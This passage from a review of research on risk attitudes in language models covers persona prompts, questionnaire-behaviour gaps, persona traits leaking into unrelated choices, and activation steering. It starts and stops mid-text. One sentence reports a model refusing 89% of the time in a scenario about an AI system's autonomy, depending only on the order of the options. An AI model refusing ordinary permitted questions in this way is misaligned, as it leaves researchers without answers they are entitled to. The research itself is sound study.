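| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 9.18 | 7.76 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 9.58 | 8.34 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.86 | 9.58 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.10 |
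| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |

The first five models were more cautious when choosing for a person than for themselves. The other three models in the panel, like GPT-5.6 Sol, made no meaningful distinction between the two. When the prompt linked the tokens to a consequence, such as extra computing power for the model or money for a person, 20 of the 42 usable comparisons showed a reliable shift, 18 of them towards caution.

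Even models that gave the same answer to every paraphrase of a question changed their risk attitude when the amounts changed. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral about a gamble worth $10 on average, but gave up about 8% of the expected value for certainty when the gamble was worth $10 million. Claude Sonnet 5 gave up 10% at the smaller amount and 24% at the larger.

Mikaelson and colleagues also wrote 13 realistic scenarios, such as choosing a crop variety or deciding how much an AI system may do without human review. They first measured how each model responds to gambles described only in numbers, then tested whether the scenarios changed its choices further. Claude Opus 5 became more cautious in nine of the 13. Only one scenario changed the choices of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro. In it, a teachers' pension fund chooses between a certain 5.5% a year and an even chance of 12%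 or 2%. The team suggests this is because the training data contain specific advice about prudent investing. Whatever the reason, these three models' answers to abstract gambles would be a poor guide to how they invest, which is what most persona experiments mainly try to predict.

Across the 13 scenarios and eight versions of the token game, newer models were mostly more consistent than older ones. The setting moved Claude Sonnet 4 in 11 of the 21 cases, GPT-4o in 10 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 13, but it moved each of their successors in one case at most. Two other language models then read the replies to look for the reason. The older models had usually calculated the expected value too, but they more often let the story override it. Among GPT replies that followed the expected value, the share that never discussed the scenario rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. (A model's written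 reasoning may not reflect how it actually reached its answer.)

This makes consistency a less convincing sign of an underlying attitude. A calculation or other simple rule gives the same result however one words the question. When a bad outcome in a scenario would close a bridge or cause regulators to seize a bank, models avoided the risk, and rewording hardly changed their answers. A persona that gave a model a simple rule such as "never gamble" would look just as consistent. The two most cautious personas in the foraging game, whose agents never left the safest location, may have worked this way.

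Some prompt formats lead a model to refuse, so its choices can't be measured. Claude Opus 5.5 refused so many questions that the team left it out of the main analysis. In the scenario about an AI system's autonomy, it refused 89% of the time when the prompt described the gamble first and 1% of the time when the sure option came first.

### Four hundred personas in three formats

The experiments so far in this section show what models do without a persona. *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* took 400 personas through three formats. The personas were short biographies of 200 men and 200 women, evenly divided among four age groups from 20 to 60. A team at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology had Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, both small open-weight models, label each person as risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse. Playing the same people, the models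 then divided $10 between a share fund and government bonds, and accepted or rejected sure amounts in place of gambles. From the last of these the team estimated the parameters of prospect theory:

| | Llama: men | Llama: women | OLMo: men | OLMo: women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled risk-averse | 24.5% | 94.5% | 16.0% | 90.0% |
| Put into shares | $6.33 | $5.11 | $7.13 | $6.50 |
| Sensitivity to gains (α) | 1.218 | 1.219 | 1.005 | 1.005 |
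| Sensitivity to losses (β) | 1.121 | 1.120 | 0.997 | 0.995 |
| Loss aversion (λ) | 0.52 | 0.49 | 1.03 | 1.04 |

Both models labelled nearly all the women risk-averse and invested somewhat less in shares for them, but treated men and women almost identically in the gambles. Age followed the same pattern. Llama labelled 54% of people in their 20s risk-averse and invested $6.51 for them, compared with 72% and $4.31 for people in their 50s, but α in the gambles was nearly the same for both groups.

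The team concludes that the models cope with simple tasks and fail at complex ones. The gambling prompt included an instruction to let the persona's risk preference decide where to switch from accepting to rejecting, so missing instructions can't be the cause. But the gaps between the sure amounts may have hidden some of the effect. In the team's example, a gamble is worth $130 on average and the nearest sure amounts are $141.42 and $125.99. A risk-neutral person and a slightly cautious person who values the gamble at $127 would both accept $141.42 and reject $125.99.

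The labels, by contrast, probably exaggerate small differences. A model that treats women as only slightly more cautious than men could still label almost all women risk-averse, because it has only three possible answers. The $1.22 difference in Llama's investments is more consistent with a slight difference in caution than with the 70-point gap between its labels. So the personas may have had a modest effect throughout, which the labels exaggerated and the list of sure amounts concealed. In either case, the labels would have badly misled anyone who used them to predict the gambles.

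### What the alignment method repaired

The team tried to close the gap with direct preference optimisation, a form of fine-tuning that makes one text more likely and another less likely. For a persona labelled risk-loving, for example, the training favoured a statement about the thrill of risky bets over one about preferring lower-risk options. The labels came from the classification task, so the training used the models' own predictions about people, including the prediction that nearly all women avoid risk, rather than measured preferences.

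For the test, the team wrote new personas that state their attitudes openly, such as an entrepreneur who is a financial "risk taker" and an accountant who avoids speculation. Before training, Llama's α was slightly higher for the risk-averse personas (1.220) than for the risk-seeking ones (1.208), the reverse of the expected order. Training corrected the order, but the values were almost equal, at 1.212 and 1.213. If the model doesn't distort probabilities, the risk-averse personas would pay $56.43 for a 50% chance of $100 and the risk-seeking ones $56.48. Both prices are above the gamble's average payout of $50, so even the risk-averse personas would be risk-seeking.

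Loss aversion improved more. Before training, Llama's λ was 0.32 for the risk-averse personas and 0.42 for the risk-seeking ones, again the wrong way round. After training, it was 0.55 and 0.16, a clear separation in the right direction, although a λ below 1 means that the cautious accountant still weighs losses less than gains.

The team also seems to be mistaken in counting a change in β as a success. It expects personas that seek risk when facing losses to have a high β, but in its formula a higher β makes the model more averse to such risks. With the fitted values and undistorted probabilities, the trained Llama would pay about $57 as a risk-seeking persona and $54 as a risk-averse one to escape an even chance of losing $100. Before training, it would have paid $54 and $56, respectively. Training therefore appears to have reversed a correct ordering of the personas for gambles with only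 losses.

The models' scores on a general knowledge test didn't change. The team retested the models' risk-taking only with gambles, so it is unclear whether the training also affected the labels or the investments.

### Questionnaires and the card task

Personality questionnaires are less directly related to gambling than risk labels are. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared questionnaire answers with behaviour in 12 models, from the small Qwen2.5 1.5B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The questionnaires covered the Big Five and self-regulation (the ability to control oneself and pursue goals). The behavioural tests included the Columbia Card Task and tests of social bias, honesty and sycophancy (changing an answer to agree with the user).

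Without specific personas, only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of these, 52% ran in the direction expected from research on people, compared with 50% by chance. The largest Qwen model was the only one clearly above chance, with 82% of its links in the expected direction.

Han and colleagues then gave models personas built from trait words, in three styles of prompt, but tested them on only two of the tasks. An agreeable persona should have made models more sycophantic, and a self-regulated one should have made them turn over fewer cards. They checked how well each score predicted whether a model had been given the persona. For each standard deviation increase in the questionnaire's self-regulation score, the odds that the model had the self-regulated persona were about 9 to 18 times higher, depending on the prompt style. For the number of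 cards, the multiplier was between 0.87 and 1.22, and none of the three results was significant. The agreeable persona raised agreeableness scores even more clearly, but its effect on sycophancy was weak and depended on the prompt style.

So the personas changed the models' self-reports but had no detectable effect on how many cards the models turned over. However, this analysis estimates one effect for all 12 models, so opposite effects would cancel out if the persona made some models bolder and others more cautious. The persona also affected more traits than its name suggests, raising conscientiousness scores more than self-regulation scores and lowering openness and agreeableness.

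The null result for cards is in line with GPT-4o's lottery prices, which conscientiousness didn't change either. But self-regulation is a trait, so the result is only weak evidence about the effect of a risk persona such as "you are risk-averse".

### Stated intentions

Big Five items are deliberately general, which may be why they predict so little. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) followed up in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* by asking 11 models about their intentions for one particular task. An item for the card game reads roughly "I intend to flip cards carefully". They ran each model in 54 conditions, varying the randomness of the output, the system prompt and the policy described in the questionnaire, such as avoiding losses or seeking gains. They then correlated each model's answers with its behaviour across these conditions.

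| | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Card task | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, the average for honesty, sycophancy and the card task was 0.40. The best Big Five traits reached only 0.06 to 0.07 on these tasks. The theory behind the intention items applies to behaviour under voluntary control, which excludes implicit bias. On implicit bias, models that stated a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes produced more of them.

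Part of the agreement between self-reports and behaviour may come from the questionnaire itself. In the study, models asked to evaluate a policy tended to adopt it, so questions about careful card-flipping could work as a mild task instruction. When the questionnaire was no longer in the conversation, the correlation disappeared for sycophancy, which fits this explanation well, but mostly survived for honesty, which does not. Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B also kept a clear positive correlation overall, while Qwen3 235B's dropped from 0.72 to −0.14. Self-reports can therefore predict behaviour in a separate conversation, but only for some tasks and a few models.

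The card task result is less clear. Its correlation was already low, and the drop to 0.12 was not significant. The measures were also unreliable. Stated intentions for the card game correlated at only 0.23 between the two arrangements, and card-turning at 0.41. The correlation between intentions and card-turning could therefore reach only about √(0.23 × 0.41) = 0.31, even if intentions and behaviour matched perfectly. The low correlation may reflect noise as much as a real difference between what models say and what they do.

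Kocielnik and colleagues also repeated the experiment with 30 character descriptions in place of varied settings. Self-reports became more consistent between conversations in 75% of model-task combinations. Yet no model that had lost its agreement between self-report and behaviour regained it. The correlation for the card task didn't change significantly, and the correlation for honesty fell from 0.53 to 0.38. The characters were chosen for their variety rather than their attitudes to risk, so they may have had little to do with a card game. Later steering experiments by Kocielnik and colleagues address whether models compute ratings and actions from different internal representations.

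### The comparison with people

People's risk measures also agree poorly, so it may be unfair to expect more of a model. In Frey and colleagues' data, questionnaires and behavioural tasks correlated at only 0.06 on average. By that standard, correlations of 0.12 and 0.22 for the card task are not low. The human data also weaken the conclusion that Han and colleagues draw from their models' trait scores. If people's questionnaire answers hardly predict how many cards they turn over, a model's failure to do better isn't a problem specific to language models.

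Models do less well when the comparison is with stated intentions. Kocielnik and colleagues cite a correlation of about 0.47 between people's intentions and their behaviour. The models' average correlation in a shared conversation is close to that, at 0.40, but their correlation on the card task is well below it. The human figure covers many kinds of behaviour, though, and people's correlation might also be lower on a card game.

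The objection is weaker against the experiments with personas, which change one model instead of comparing different people. The personas in Han and colleagues' experiment greatly changed the questionnaire scores, and we can't infer from Frey and colleagues' figures how people would play cards after such a change.

How much consistency to expect also depends on what the model is for. A researcher who simulates investors should want the model's questionnaire answers and portfolios to agree only as loosely as people's do, because a persona with the same effect on every task would make the simulation less realistic. But a company that uses a persona to keep a trading assistant cautious needs it to be cautious when it trades, and if it isn't, the losses are just as large even though people also describe themselves inaccurately.

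## What a risk persona changes besides risk choices

A risk persona specifies one attitude, but the model may add other traits to it. In Cho and colleagues' investor questionnaire, for example, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered that the risk-seeking investor would spend the money sooner, although the prompt didn't mention timing. If such added traits also influence which investment a model picks, the persona's measured effect isn't due to risk attitude alone.

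Changing one trait in a prompt can also change traits that the prompt doesn't mention, a problem that Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) call user drift in *The Illusion of Intervention*. This can happen because language models learn mostly from observational data, in which traits tend to occur together. The two models in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* labelled nearly all women risk-averse, and the same association could lead a model to imagine a risk-averse investor as a woman. Lin and colleagues recommend measuring something that the change in the prompt should not affect. If that measurement changes too, the simulated person has changed in ways that were not intended.

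### Phone cases and sales regions

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*. They use "selective control" to mean that changing one attribute of a persona changes the choices it should affect and no others. One question offers a strong tangerine phone case and a washed pewter one with the same price, fit and grip. Another offers two sales regions with the same expected volume, one with variable sales and one with stable sales. Reversing the persona's risk attitude should change the choice of region but not the choice of phone case. The test needs both questions because a model that ignored the persona would also keep choosing the same phone case.

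The persona says that the user consistently prefers either the variable or the stable option "at equal expected value", which is close to the textbook definition of risk-seeking and risk-averse. The researchers combined each version with three treatments of colour:

| Colour preference | Sentence added to the persona |
|---|---|
| Not mentioned | None |
| Stated in a direction | For example, "The user strongly prefers muted, understated finishes" |
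| Stated as absent | "The user has no consistent leaning in colour saturation" |

The shift is the difference between the probabilities of choosing tangerine under the two risk attitudes. If the model picks tangerine 70% of the time as a risk-seeking user and 50% as a risk-averse one, the shift is 0.20. Ren and colleagues counted a choice as shifted if the difference was above 0.15. A user without a colour preference doesn't have to pick each case half the time, since always picking pewter under both risk attitudes would also give a shift of zero.

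They ran 477 test cases on five open-weight models with 24 to 32 billion parameters. Some cases concern colour, and the others test whether a preference for early or late rewards affects how much sound a user wants from a device. These are the results for both kinds together:

| | Average shift: not mentioned | Average shift: no preference | Cases shifted: stated direction | Cases shifted: no preference |
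|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.74 | 0.64 | 1.7% | 76.3% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.64 | 0.47 | 1.7% | 60.4% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.0% | 59.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.53 | 0.48 | 3.6% | 52.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.65 | 0.27 | 1.3% | 37.7% |

Saying that the user had a strong preference in either direction almost eliminated the shift. Saying that the user had no preference reduced it by more than half in Qwen2.5 but hardly at all in Qwen3. The persona also had more effect when the stated preference was milder ("somewhat" instead of "strongly"), shifting up to 13% of cases in Gemma.

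A shift may not be an error when the prompt doesn't mention colour. Real risk-takers may well prefer brighter colours, and Ren and colleagues did not compare the models with people. The result with "no preference" is harder to defend, because that prompt rules out assuming a preference for brighter colours.

### How solid the result is

In these runs, four of the five models were also told that the persona was directly relevant and that they should use it wherever it applied to the choice. That instruction could easily have caused the shifts, although 45% to 72% of cases still shifted without any extra instruction when the prompt stated no preference.

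The 477 cases also use only 40 different questions, 39 of which had already appeared in the cases used to select the prompts. Ren and colleagues therefore tested 160 new questions, replacing Qwen2.5 with the smaller Qwen3.5 9B. With "no preference", 51% to 81% of the new questions shifted, including all 40 about vivid and muted colours in every model.

One explanation is that the model matches a liking for risk with a vivid colour because both are intense. To check this, the researchers also used red and blue options with equal saturation. The shift disappeared in OLMo (0 of 40 questions) and almost disappeared in Qwen3 (3 of 40), but Gemma still shifted on 39 of 40. Matching intensity may explain much of the result in some models, but it can't fully explain Gemma's.

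Forcing a choice may also partly explain the colour shift, since someone who is indifferent has no reason to choose either phone case. Adding "indifferent" and "not enough information" as possible answers eliminated the shift in Qwen2.5 and left the effect on risk choices intact. In Gemma, the shift hardly changed. In OLMo, it vanished too, but only 13% of the persona's effect on risk choices remained. The paper's summary that this option either leaves the shift high or weakens the intended effect doesn't fit the Qwen2.5 result.

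A persona's colour preference can also affect risk choices. When the persona strongly preferred muted colours, reversing its risk attitude had 24% of the usual effect on OLMo's risk choices, 43% on Qwen3's, 53% on Gemma's and 84% on Mistral's. A researcher who adds harmless details to make a persona more lifelike can therefore change its measured attitude to risk.

Newer models make similar assumptions when the prompt doesn't mention style. Ren and colleagues gave eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, 16 everyday choices, such as a plain or vivid phone wallpaper. Adding a preference for uncertain outcomes to a cautious profile made all eight more likely to choose the bolder option, by 10 to 80 percentage points. The researchers did not run the "no preference" test on these models, so the paper doesn't show whether they would pass it.

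### Funds with coloured brochures

Ren and colleagues wrote 60 choices between a volatile fund and a stable one, with a vivid colour label on one fund's brochure and a muted label on the other's. The persona had no colour preference, and the prompt said the colours were random. The researchers then swapped the labels without changing either fund's returns.

They measured the risk persona's effect as the difference between two probabilities. If a model picks the volatile fund 98% of the time as a risk-seeking investor and 3% of the time as a risk-averse one, the effect is 0.95. The last column shows how often each model correctly reported that the persona had no colour preference:

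| | No labels | Vivid label on volatile fund | Vivid label on stable fund | Correct reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.990 | 0.982 | 0.446 | 73.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.955 | 0.991 | 0.492 | 97.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.970 | 0.938 | 0.682 | 97.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.984 | 100.0% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.972 | 0.840 | 0.872 | 64.6% |
| Average | 0.977 | 0.950 | 0.695 | 86.4% |

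Swapping the labels reduced the average effect by 25.5 percentage points. This drop came from OLMo, Qwen3 and Gemma, while Qwen2.5 and Mistral showed almost none. The labels mostly weakened the effect when they conflicted with the persona. They could hardly strengthen it, because it was already near its maximum of 1 without them. In a task where the persona has a moderate effect, a vivid label on the risky option might inflate the result, though the experiment doesn't test this.

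Misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. The models identified the more volatile fund 99% of the time, and the colour didn't change how risky Qwen3 and Gemma judged a fund to be. These two models also almost always reported correctly that their persona had no colour preference. Mistral's reports were the least accurate, but it had almost no gap. Asking a model what its persona prefers is therefore a poor way to check whether colour will affect its choices.

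An instruction to ignore the colours cut Gemma's gap from 26 to 10 points but barely changed OLMo's. Researchers commonly deal with this kind of problem by using both label arrangements equally often and averaging the results. This cancels the advantage of either colour but doesn't restore the original effect. OLMo's average over the two arrangements is 0.71, compared with 0.99 without labels.

### How the risk attitude reaches the colour choice

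Ren and colleagues traced the shift through the models' attention, the operation by which a model uses earlier parts of a prompt when processing later ones. The risk attitude could affect the colour choice in two ways. The model could mix the sentence about risk into its representation of the sentence about colour while processing the persona. Or it could process the persona correctly and then draw directly on the risk sentence when comparing the phone cases.

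The researchers blocked each route in turn on 80 questions for which the persona stated no preference. Blocking attention from the colour sentence to the risk sentence reduced the shift in Gemma but increased it in the other four models. Blocking attention from the options and the question to the risk sentence reduced the shift in all five models, by 72% to 88%, and the models could still report that the persona had stated no preference. These results are good evidence that most of the influence enters while the model compares the options.

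It also suggests why a strong colour preference counteracts the risk persona's effect on colour choice, while a "no preference" sentence doesn't. When the researchers replaced the information carried by the "no preference" sentence with that of a sentence stating a preference, but left the attention pattern unchanged, the shift fell by 87% to 99%. The model still reads the risk sentence, but the stated preference outweighs it. "No preference" favours neither colour, so even a weak association with risk can determine the choice.

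Telling the model not to let the persona affect unrelated choices has the same weakness. In a separate test on GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 with three personas, this instruction contained the persona's influence in 5 of 31 cases. Limiting the persona to decisions about risk or money and giving it ordinary, understated tastes elsewhere succeeded in 23. But this gives the user a preference for ordinary things rather than no preference.

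Blocking attention to the risk sentence isn't a solution either, because the model needs to read that sentence when it chooses a sales region. The researchers blocked growing shares of the attention heads, the parallel units that carry out attention, beginning with those that contributed most to the choice:

| Heads blocked | Average unwanted shift | Intended effect remaining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 100% |
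| 5% | 0.23 | 90% |
| 10% | 0.16 | 71% |
| 20% | 0.10 | 52% |
| All | 0.07 | 3% |

These are averages over the five models, and the intended effect covers questions about both risk and the timing of rewards. The intended and unwanted effects evidently arise through the same mechanism. To keep only the intended effect, a model would have to apply the risk sentence to some questions and not to others.

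### Risk descriptions without the trait word

If a persona works only because it contains the word "risk-seeking", a description of the same attitude in other words should have less effect. Ren and colleagues compared five wordings on 18 questions about risk and 94 about style, this time without stating any style preference:

| Wording | Shift on risk questions | Shift on style questions |
|---|---|---|
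| "The user is risk-seeking" | 15.48 | 9.06 |
| Comfortable with uncertainty and accepts a possible worse outcome for a larger gain | 15.71 | 8.17 |
| "DAX-7-high" user, a type defined by past choices of variable over stable outcomes | 17.50 | 9.13 |
| "DAX-7" user, a type defined as applying only to uncertain outcomes, with no implications for style | 9.38 | 1.32 |
| "ZIV-4" user, an arbitrary code with no meaning | 1.64 | 1.59 |

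Each number is the change in log-odds, averaged over the same five models as in the 477 test cases. An increase of 1 multiplies the odds of choosing the risky or bold option by about 2.7. Large shifts of different sizes can all lead to probabilities near 100%, so the numbers are useful mainly for comparing the rows.

The trait word is unnecessary, since the paraphrase and the invented type had about the same effect on risk questions as "risk-seeking". Neither gave the model a cue about quantity, unlike an instruction to turn over many cards. The meaningless code had little effect, so a strange name alone doesn't explain the result. However, the paraphrase and the invented type both describe choices under uncertainty, and the invented type's examples include investments. The models may be generalising from similar choices, which requires less than applying an attitude to an unfamiliar kind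 of task.

The models gave the invented type bolder tastes even though the style questions share almost no words with the examples that define that type, so the unwanted shift doesn't depend on shared vocabulary either. GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash also showed bolder tastes when the prompt gave them an invented trait defined only by its attitude to uncertain outcomes.

The association probably comes largely from the models' original training on text. In six pairs of base and instruction-trained models with 24 to 32 billion parameters, the base model's shifts accounted for 62% to 81% of the variation in the instruction-trained model's shifts. But a prompt can redirect such associations. After 16 examples in which two normally associated preferences went in opposite directions, the shift clearly reversed in four of the five main models.

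These results make it harder to test whether a persona has induced a single risk attitude. Paraphrases had the same effect, which is one sign of such an attitude, but they would also have the same effect if the model had merely adopted the stereotype of a bold person. A model following that stereotype would take more risk in many tasks, but it would also make bold choices that don't involve risk, such as picking the tangerine phone case. A test across several risk tasks therefore needs some questions unrelated to risk.

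### What an effect on fund choice can prove

The experiment without colour labels is strong evidence that the persona caused these models to choose differently between funds, but weaker evidence about how finely they apply a risk attitude. The 60 choices include 20 in which the volatile fund had a higher average return and 20 in which it had a lower one. Since the effect averaged 0.977 over all 60, it must have been at least 0.93 within each group of 20. The risk-seeking investor therefore nearly always took the volatile fund, even when it paid less on average, and the risk-averse investor nearly always refused it, even when it paid more. Simply following the rule "pick the volatile one" or "pick the stable one" would produce almost the same results as weighing risk against return.

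A large effect also doesn't show that only risk attitude changed. The effect for Qwen3 was 0.99 when the vivid label was on the volatile fund, and swapping the labels halved it. Someone who saw only the first arrangement would have no reason to suspect this. Real investments come with names, designs and descriptions, like the "cutting edge" company in Borman and colleagues' simulation, and a researcher can't always remove them.

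Adding more simulated investors doesn't remove the bias from a persona's unwanted influence. Suppose two funds differ only in colour, and the persona raises each investor's probability of picking the vivid one from 0.5 to 0.5 + δ. With *n* investors, the standard error of the observed share is about 1/(2√n), so the bias is about 2δ√n standard errors. A bias of 5 percentage points is one standard error with 100 investors, which is easy to dismiss as chance, but four standard errors with 1,600, which looks like a clear finding.

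## Steering risk-taking through a model's internal activations

The experiments with phone cases suggest that models refer back to a persona's risk sentence when they compare the options, so the sentence can affect a questionnaire and a gamble differently because its wording fits one better than the other. Activation steering avoids this by keeping both prompts as they are and altering the model's activations in the same way for each. If a single attitude to risk influences both the questionnaire answers and the gambling choices, strengthening it should change both.

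### Building a direction from contrasting examples

Suppose a model's activations were just two numbers, averaging (5, 4) over texts about bold people and (1, 1) over texts about cautious people. Subtracting the averages gives the direction (4, 3). This cancels what the two sets of texts have in common but keeps everything that differs between them, including differences the researcher didn't want. If the first number tracks boldness but the second tracks large quantities, adding (4, 3) to the activations makes the model bolder and also more likely to give large numbers. Real activations have thousands of numbers, and nobody can tell what a direction contains just by looking at them.

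A researcher can find a steering direction from descriptions of people or by comparing situations where the model itself chose boldly with situations where it chose cautiously. A strong enough push in any direction disturbs the model's answers, so the experiment needs to test random directions of the same strength for comparison.

### Directions from Gemma's choices and prices

In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths derived directions from the decisions of Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight Google model from 2024. The model repeatedly chose between two gambles, each with its own chances of paying $0, $50 or $100. The gamble it chose stayed for the next round and was paired with a new random one. The prompt contained no record of earlier choices.

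In this process, the model tends to hold the gambles it chooses more often. If it picks gamble A over gamble B 75% of the time, then when these are the only two options, it holds A three times as often as B. The gambles it has held over 3,000 choices therefore form a map of its preferences. This is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard sampling method in statistics. The researchers made a second map from the prices the model would pay for the same gambles.

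They then asked Gemma to rate in one word how appealing each gamble was, recorded its activations, and used regression to predict each map from those activations. The weights from each regression became a steering direction. For comparison, they built a third direction from a list of words such as "danger" and a list of words such as "safety".

The test gave Gemma four decisions. Two were between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a certain $3,000, and between a 5% chance of $100 and a certain $5. The other two used the same amounts as losses. Adding the direction from choices or the direction from prices made Gemma gamble more, and subtracting either made it gamble less. The direction from words had little effect.

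This is decent evidence that a model's own decisions are a better starting point than risk vocabulary, but it's less clear that the directions represent an attitude to risk. Even a very cautious chooser prefers a 90% chance of $100 to a 10% chance, so a map of preferences also reflects how good each gamble is. Adding the direction may just make gambles look better. Zhu and colleagues also didn't use random directions as controls, and they picked the best layer for each direction by its effect on the same four decisions. For choices and prices, this was layer 39, close to the output. The risky gamble is option A in their printed prompt, and the paper doesn't mention swapping the letters in this test. If the letters were fixed, steering at such a late layer could work partly by making the model more likely to output the letter A.

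The researchers used the same methods to steer Gemma's ratings of how risky 150 real events are, such as bungee jumping or cheating on an exam. The direction from choices had the largest effect, whether they steered towards risk or caution. The paper concludes that directions from the model's behaviour consistently worked better than the one from words, but its own statistics contradict this. The direction from prices worked less well than the one from words when steering towards caution.

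In a third format, Gemma completed sentences that began "I think" and named one of the events. With the direction from choices, Gemma called stealing an extra cable TV connection "a slightly more minor offense" after a push towards risk and "not ethical" after a push towards caution. But with the direction from prices, it called riding a motorcycle "absolutely amazing" after a push towards caution. The researchers presented the completions as word clouds and examples and did not score them, so these results add little evidence.

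Zhu and colleagues showed that their method can change a model's responses in gambles, ratings and free text, but they did not show that one internal change affects all three. They built a separate direction at each layer and chose the layer that worked best for each format. The direction from choices worked best at layer 39 for gambles but at layer 8 for ratings. The directions at these two layers may have little in common, because in the four models that Kocielnik and colleagues studied, most directions built with one method were almost unrelated once the layers were eight apart.

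They couldn't test this in their replication with the smaller Gemma 2 2B either. That model took the risky option every time, so steering had no visible effect on its gambles, although it still changed the ratings.

### One push in two games and two questionnaires

Kocielnik and colleagues used the same layers for every test. They steered Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Ministral 3 8B, all open-weight models, in the Columbia Card Task and BART and on two questionnaires. In both games, the model said in advance how many cards it would turn over or how many times it would pump. The researchers read the probability of every possible answer directly from the model, and scored the card game as:

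log P(more than 16 cards) − log P(16 cards or fewer)

They scored BART in the same way. For the two questionnaires, DOSPERT and the Big Five Inventory (BFI), they compared the probabilities of high and low ratings. They combined the five traits of the BFI, which doesn't mention risk, into the "risk-taking" profile that Nicholson and colleagues had found in people.

The team set the strength of the push to one standard deviation of the model's activations along the direction, measured separately for each task. They ran every test with the direction added and with it subtracted, and called the difference in results the swing. They repeated this under 20 conditions, including unrelated roles such as a makeup artist, narrower ranges of layers and other wordings of the examples.

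For comparison, they steered each model with eight random directions. A direction counted as effective if its average swing went the intended way and was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the mean of the random directions' swings.

The nine ways of building a direction fall into four families:

- **Task instructions:** commands to take or avoid risk in the game, or statements of intent to follow a "gain-seeking" or "loss-averse" strategy in it.
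- **Own choices:** rounds of a game where the model would go far and rounds where it would stop early. The team either subtracted the averages or trained a classifier to separate the two.
- **Risk descriptions:** people who take or avoid the kinds of risk in DOSPERT, thrill-seekers and their opposites, or "risk-seeking and bold" and cautious personas.
- **Big Five profiles:** descriptions of the full risk-taking profile and its opposite, or five separate trait directions added together.

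These are the median swings, in standard deviations of the random swings:

| Source of the direction | Effective in the games | Median swing: games | Median swing: questionnaires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 11 of 16 | 6.2 | 6.9 (BFI), 33.4 (DOSPERT) |
| Own choices | 16 of 16 | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Risk descriptions | 0 of 24 | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five profiles | 0 of 16 | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Directions built from risk descriptions and those built from Big Five profiles changed choices in the games in none of 40 tests in total, but changed questionnaire answers in 31 of 40. The null result for Big Five profiles resembles the one in *The Personality Illusion*, where a self-regulated persona changed questionnaire scores but not card choices. The null result for risk descriptions is more surprising, because one of them mentions betting a large sum on a single hand of cards, yet the direction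 built from it didn't make any model turn over more cards.

Steering more strongly didn't help. The team raised the strength to eight times the standard level for two methods from each of these families, and their average effect on the games stayed between 0 and 1.3 standard deviations. When Qwen played the card game, several of these directions made it more cautious instead.

### From one game to the other

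The directions from a model's own choices had by far the largest effect on the games, but almost only on the game that supplied the choices. Here the swings are in log-odds, so a swing of 0.85 multiplies the odds of going more than halfway by about 2.3, for example from 30% to 50%:

| Direction built from | Method | Swing: card game | Swing: BART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | Difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.12 |
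| Card game | Classifier | 1.77 | 0.09 |
| BART | Difference of averages | 0.03 | 1.63 |
| BART | Classifier | 0.03 | 0.75 |

Pooled over methods and models, these directions kept 7% of their effect in the other game, with a 95% interval from 3% to 13%. Such weak transfer is striking because the two games are similar. In both, the model decides how far to go when going further risks a loss, and it answers with a number. If the directions had changed a general appetite for risk or a general liking for large numbers, their effect should have carried over.

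This may be partly because of how the team built the directions. They ranked rounds of the card game by how many cards the model would turn over, and those rounds differ in the number of loss cards and in the size of gains and losses. A sensible player turns over more cards when the odds are good, so the directions may represent a favourable set of cards, which has no counterpart in a question about balloons.

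Lee and colleagues steered Llama and Gemma in a slot machine game, using a direction they found by comparing each bet with what the model usually bet with the same balance and at the same stage of the game. Removing this direction from the activations lowered bets by 3.7% of the balance in Gemma and 5.2% in Llama. The direction their classifier of betting behaviour relied on had no such effect, so being able to detect risk-taking in a model's activations doesn't guarantee being able to change it.

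In their tests across games in Gemma, seven of ten combinations moved as predicted. This conflicts with the 7% figure less than it seems to, because it counts how often an effect carried over, while the 7% measures how much of the effect did. All three misses were in a roulette-style game where Gemma already spun on 82% of rounds, which left little room for an increase. The games were also more alike than the card and balloon tasks, since the model bet money round after round in each of them.

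### Risk or large numbers

Directions derived from task instructions were the only family that changed both the model's choices in the games and its questionnaire answers, as one would expect if they affected an attitude to risk that influences both. However, one of the instructions includes the command to flip as many cards as possible, so the direction might do little more than push the model towards large numbers.

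As a check, Kocielnik and colleagues built 12 directions from surface features. They built one by comparing "Always turn over many cards" with the same sentence about few cards, and another by comparing the choice of a large number with the choice of a small one in neutral questions, such as how many copies to print. Others represent the format of a rating scale or agreement with questionnaire items. The direction for many cards, used alone, changed choices in the card game by 2.9 log-odds, compared with 1.9 for the command to take risks. The equivalent direction for pumps changed choices in BART by 1.5 log-odds, compared with 0.55 for the command.

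The team then removed these features from the steering directions. For a direction *v* and an unwanted direction *q* of length 1, the cleaned direction is:

v − (v · q) q

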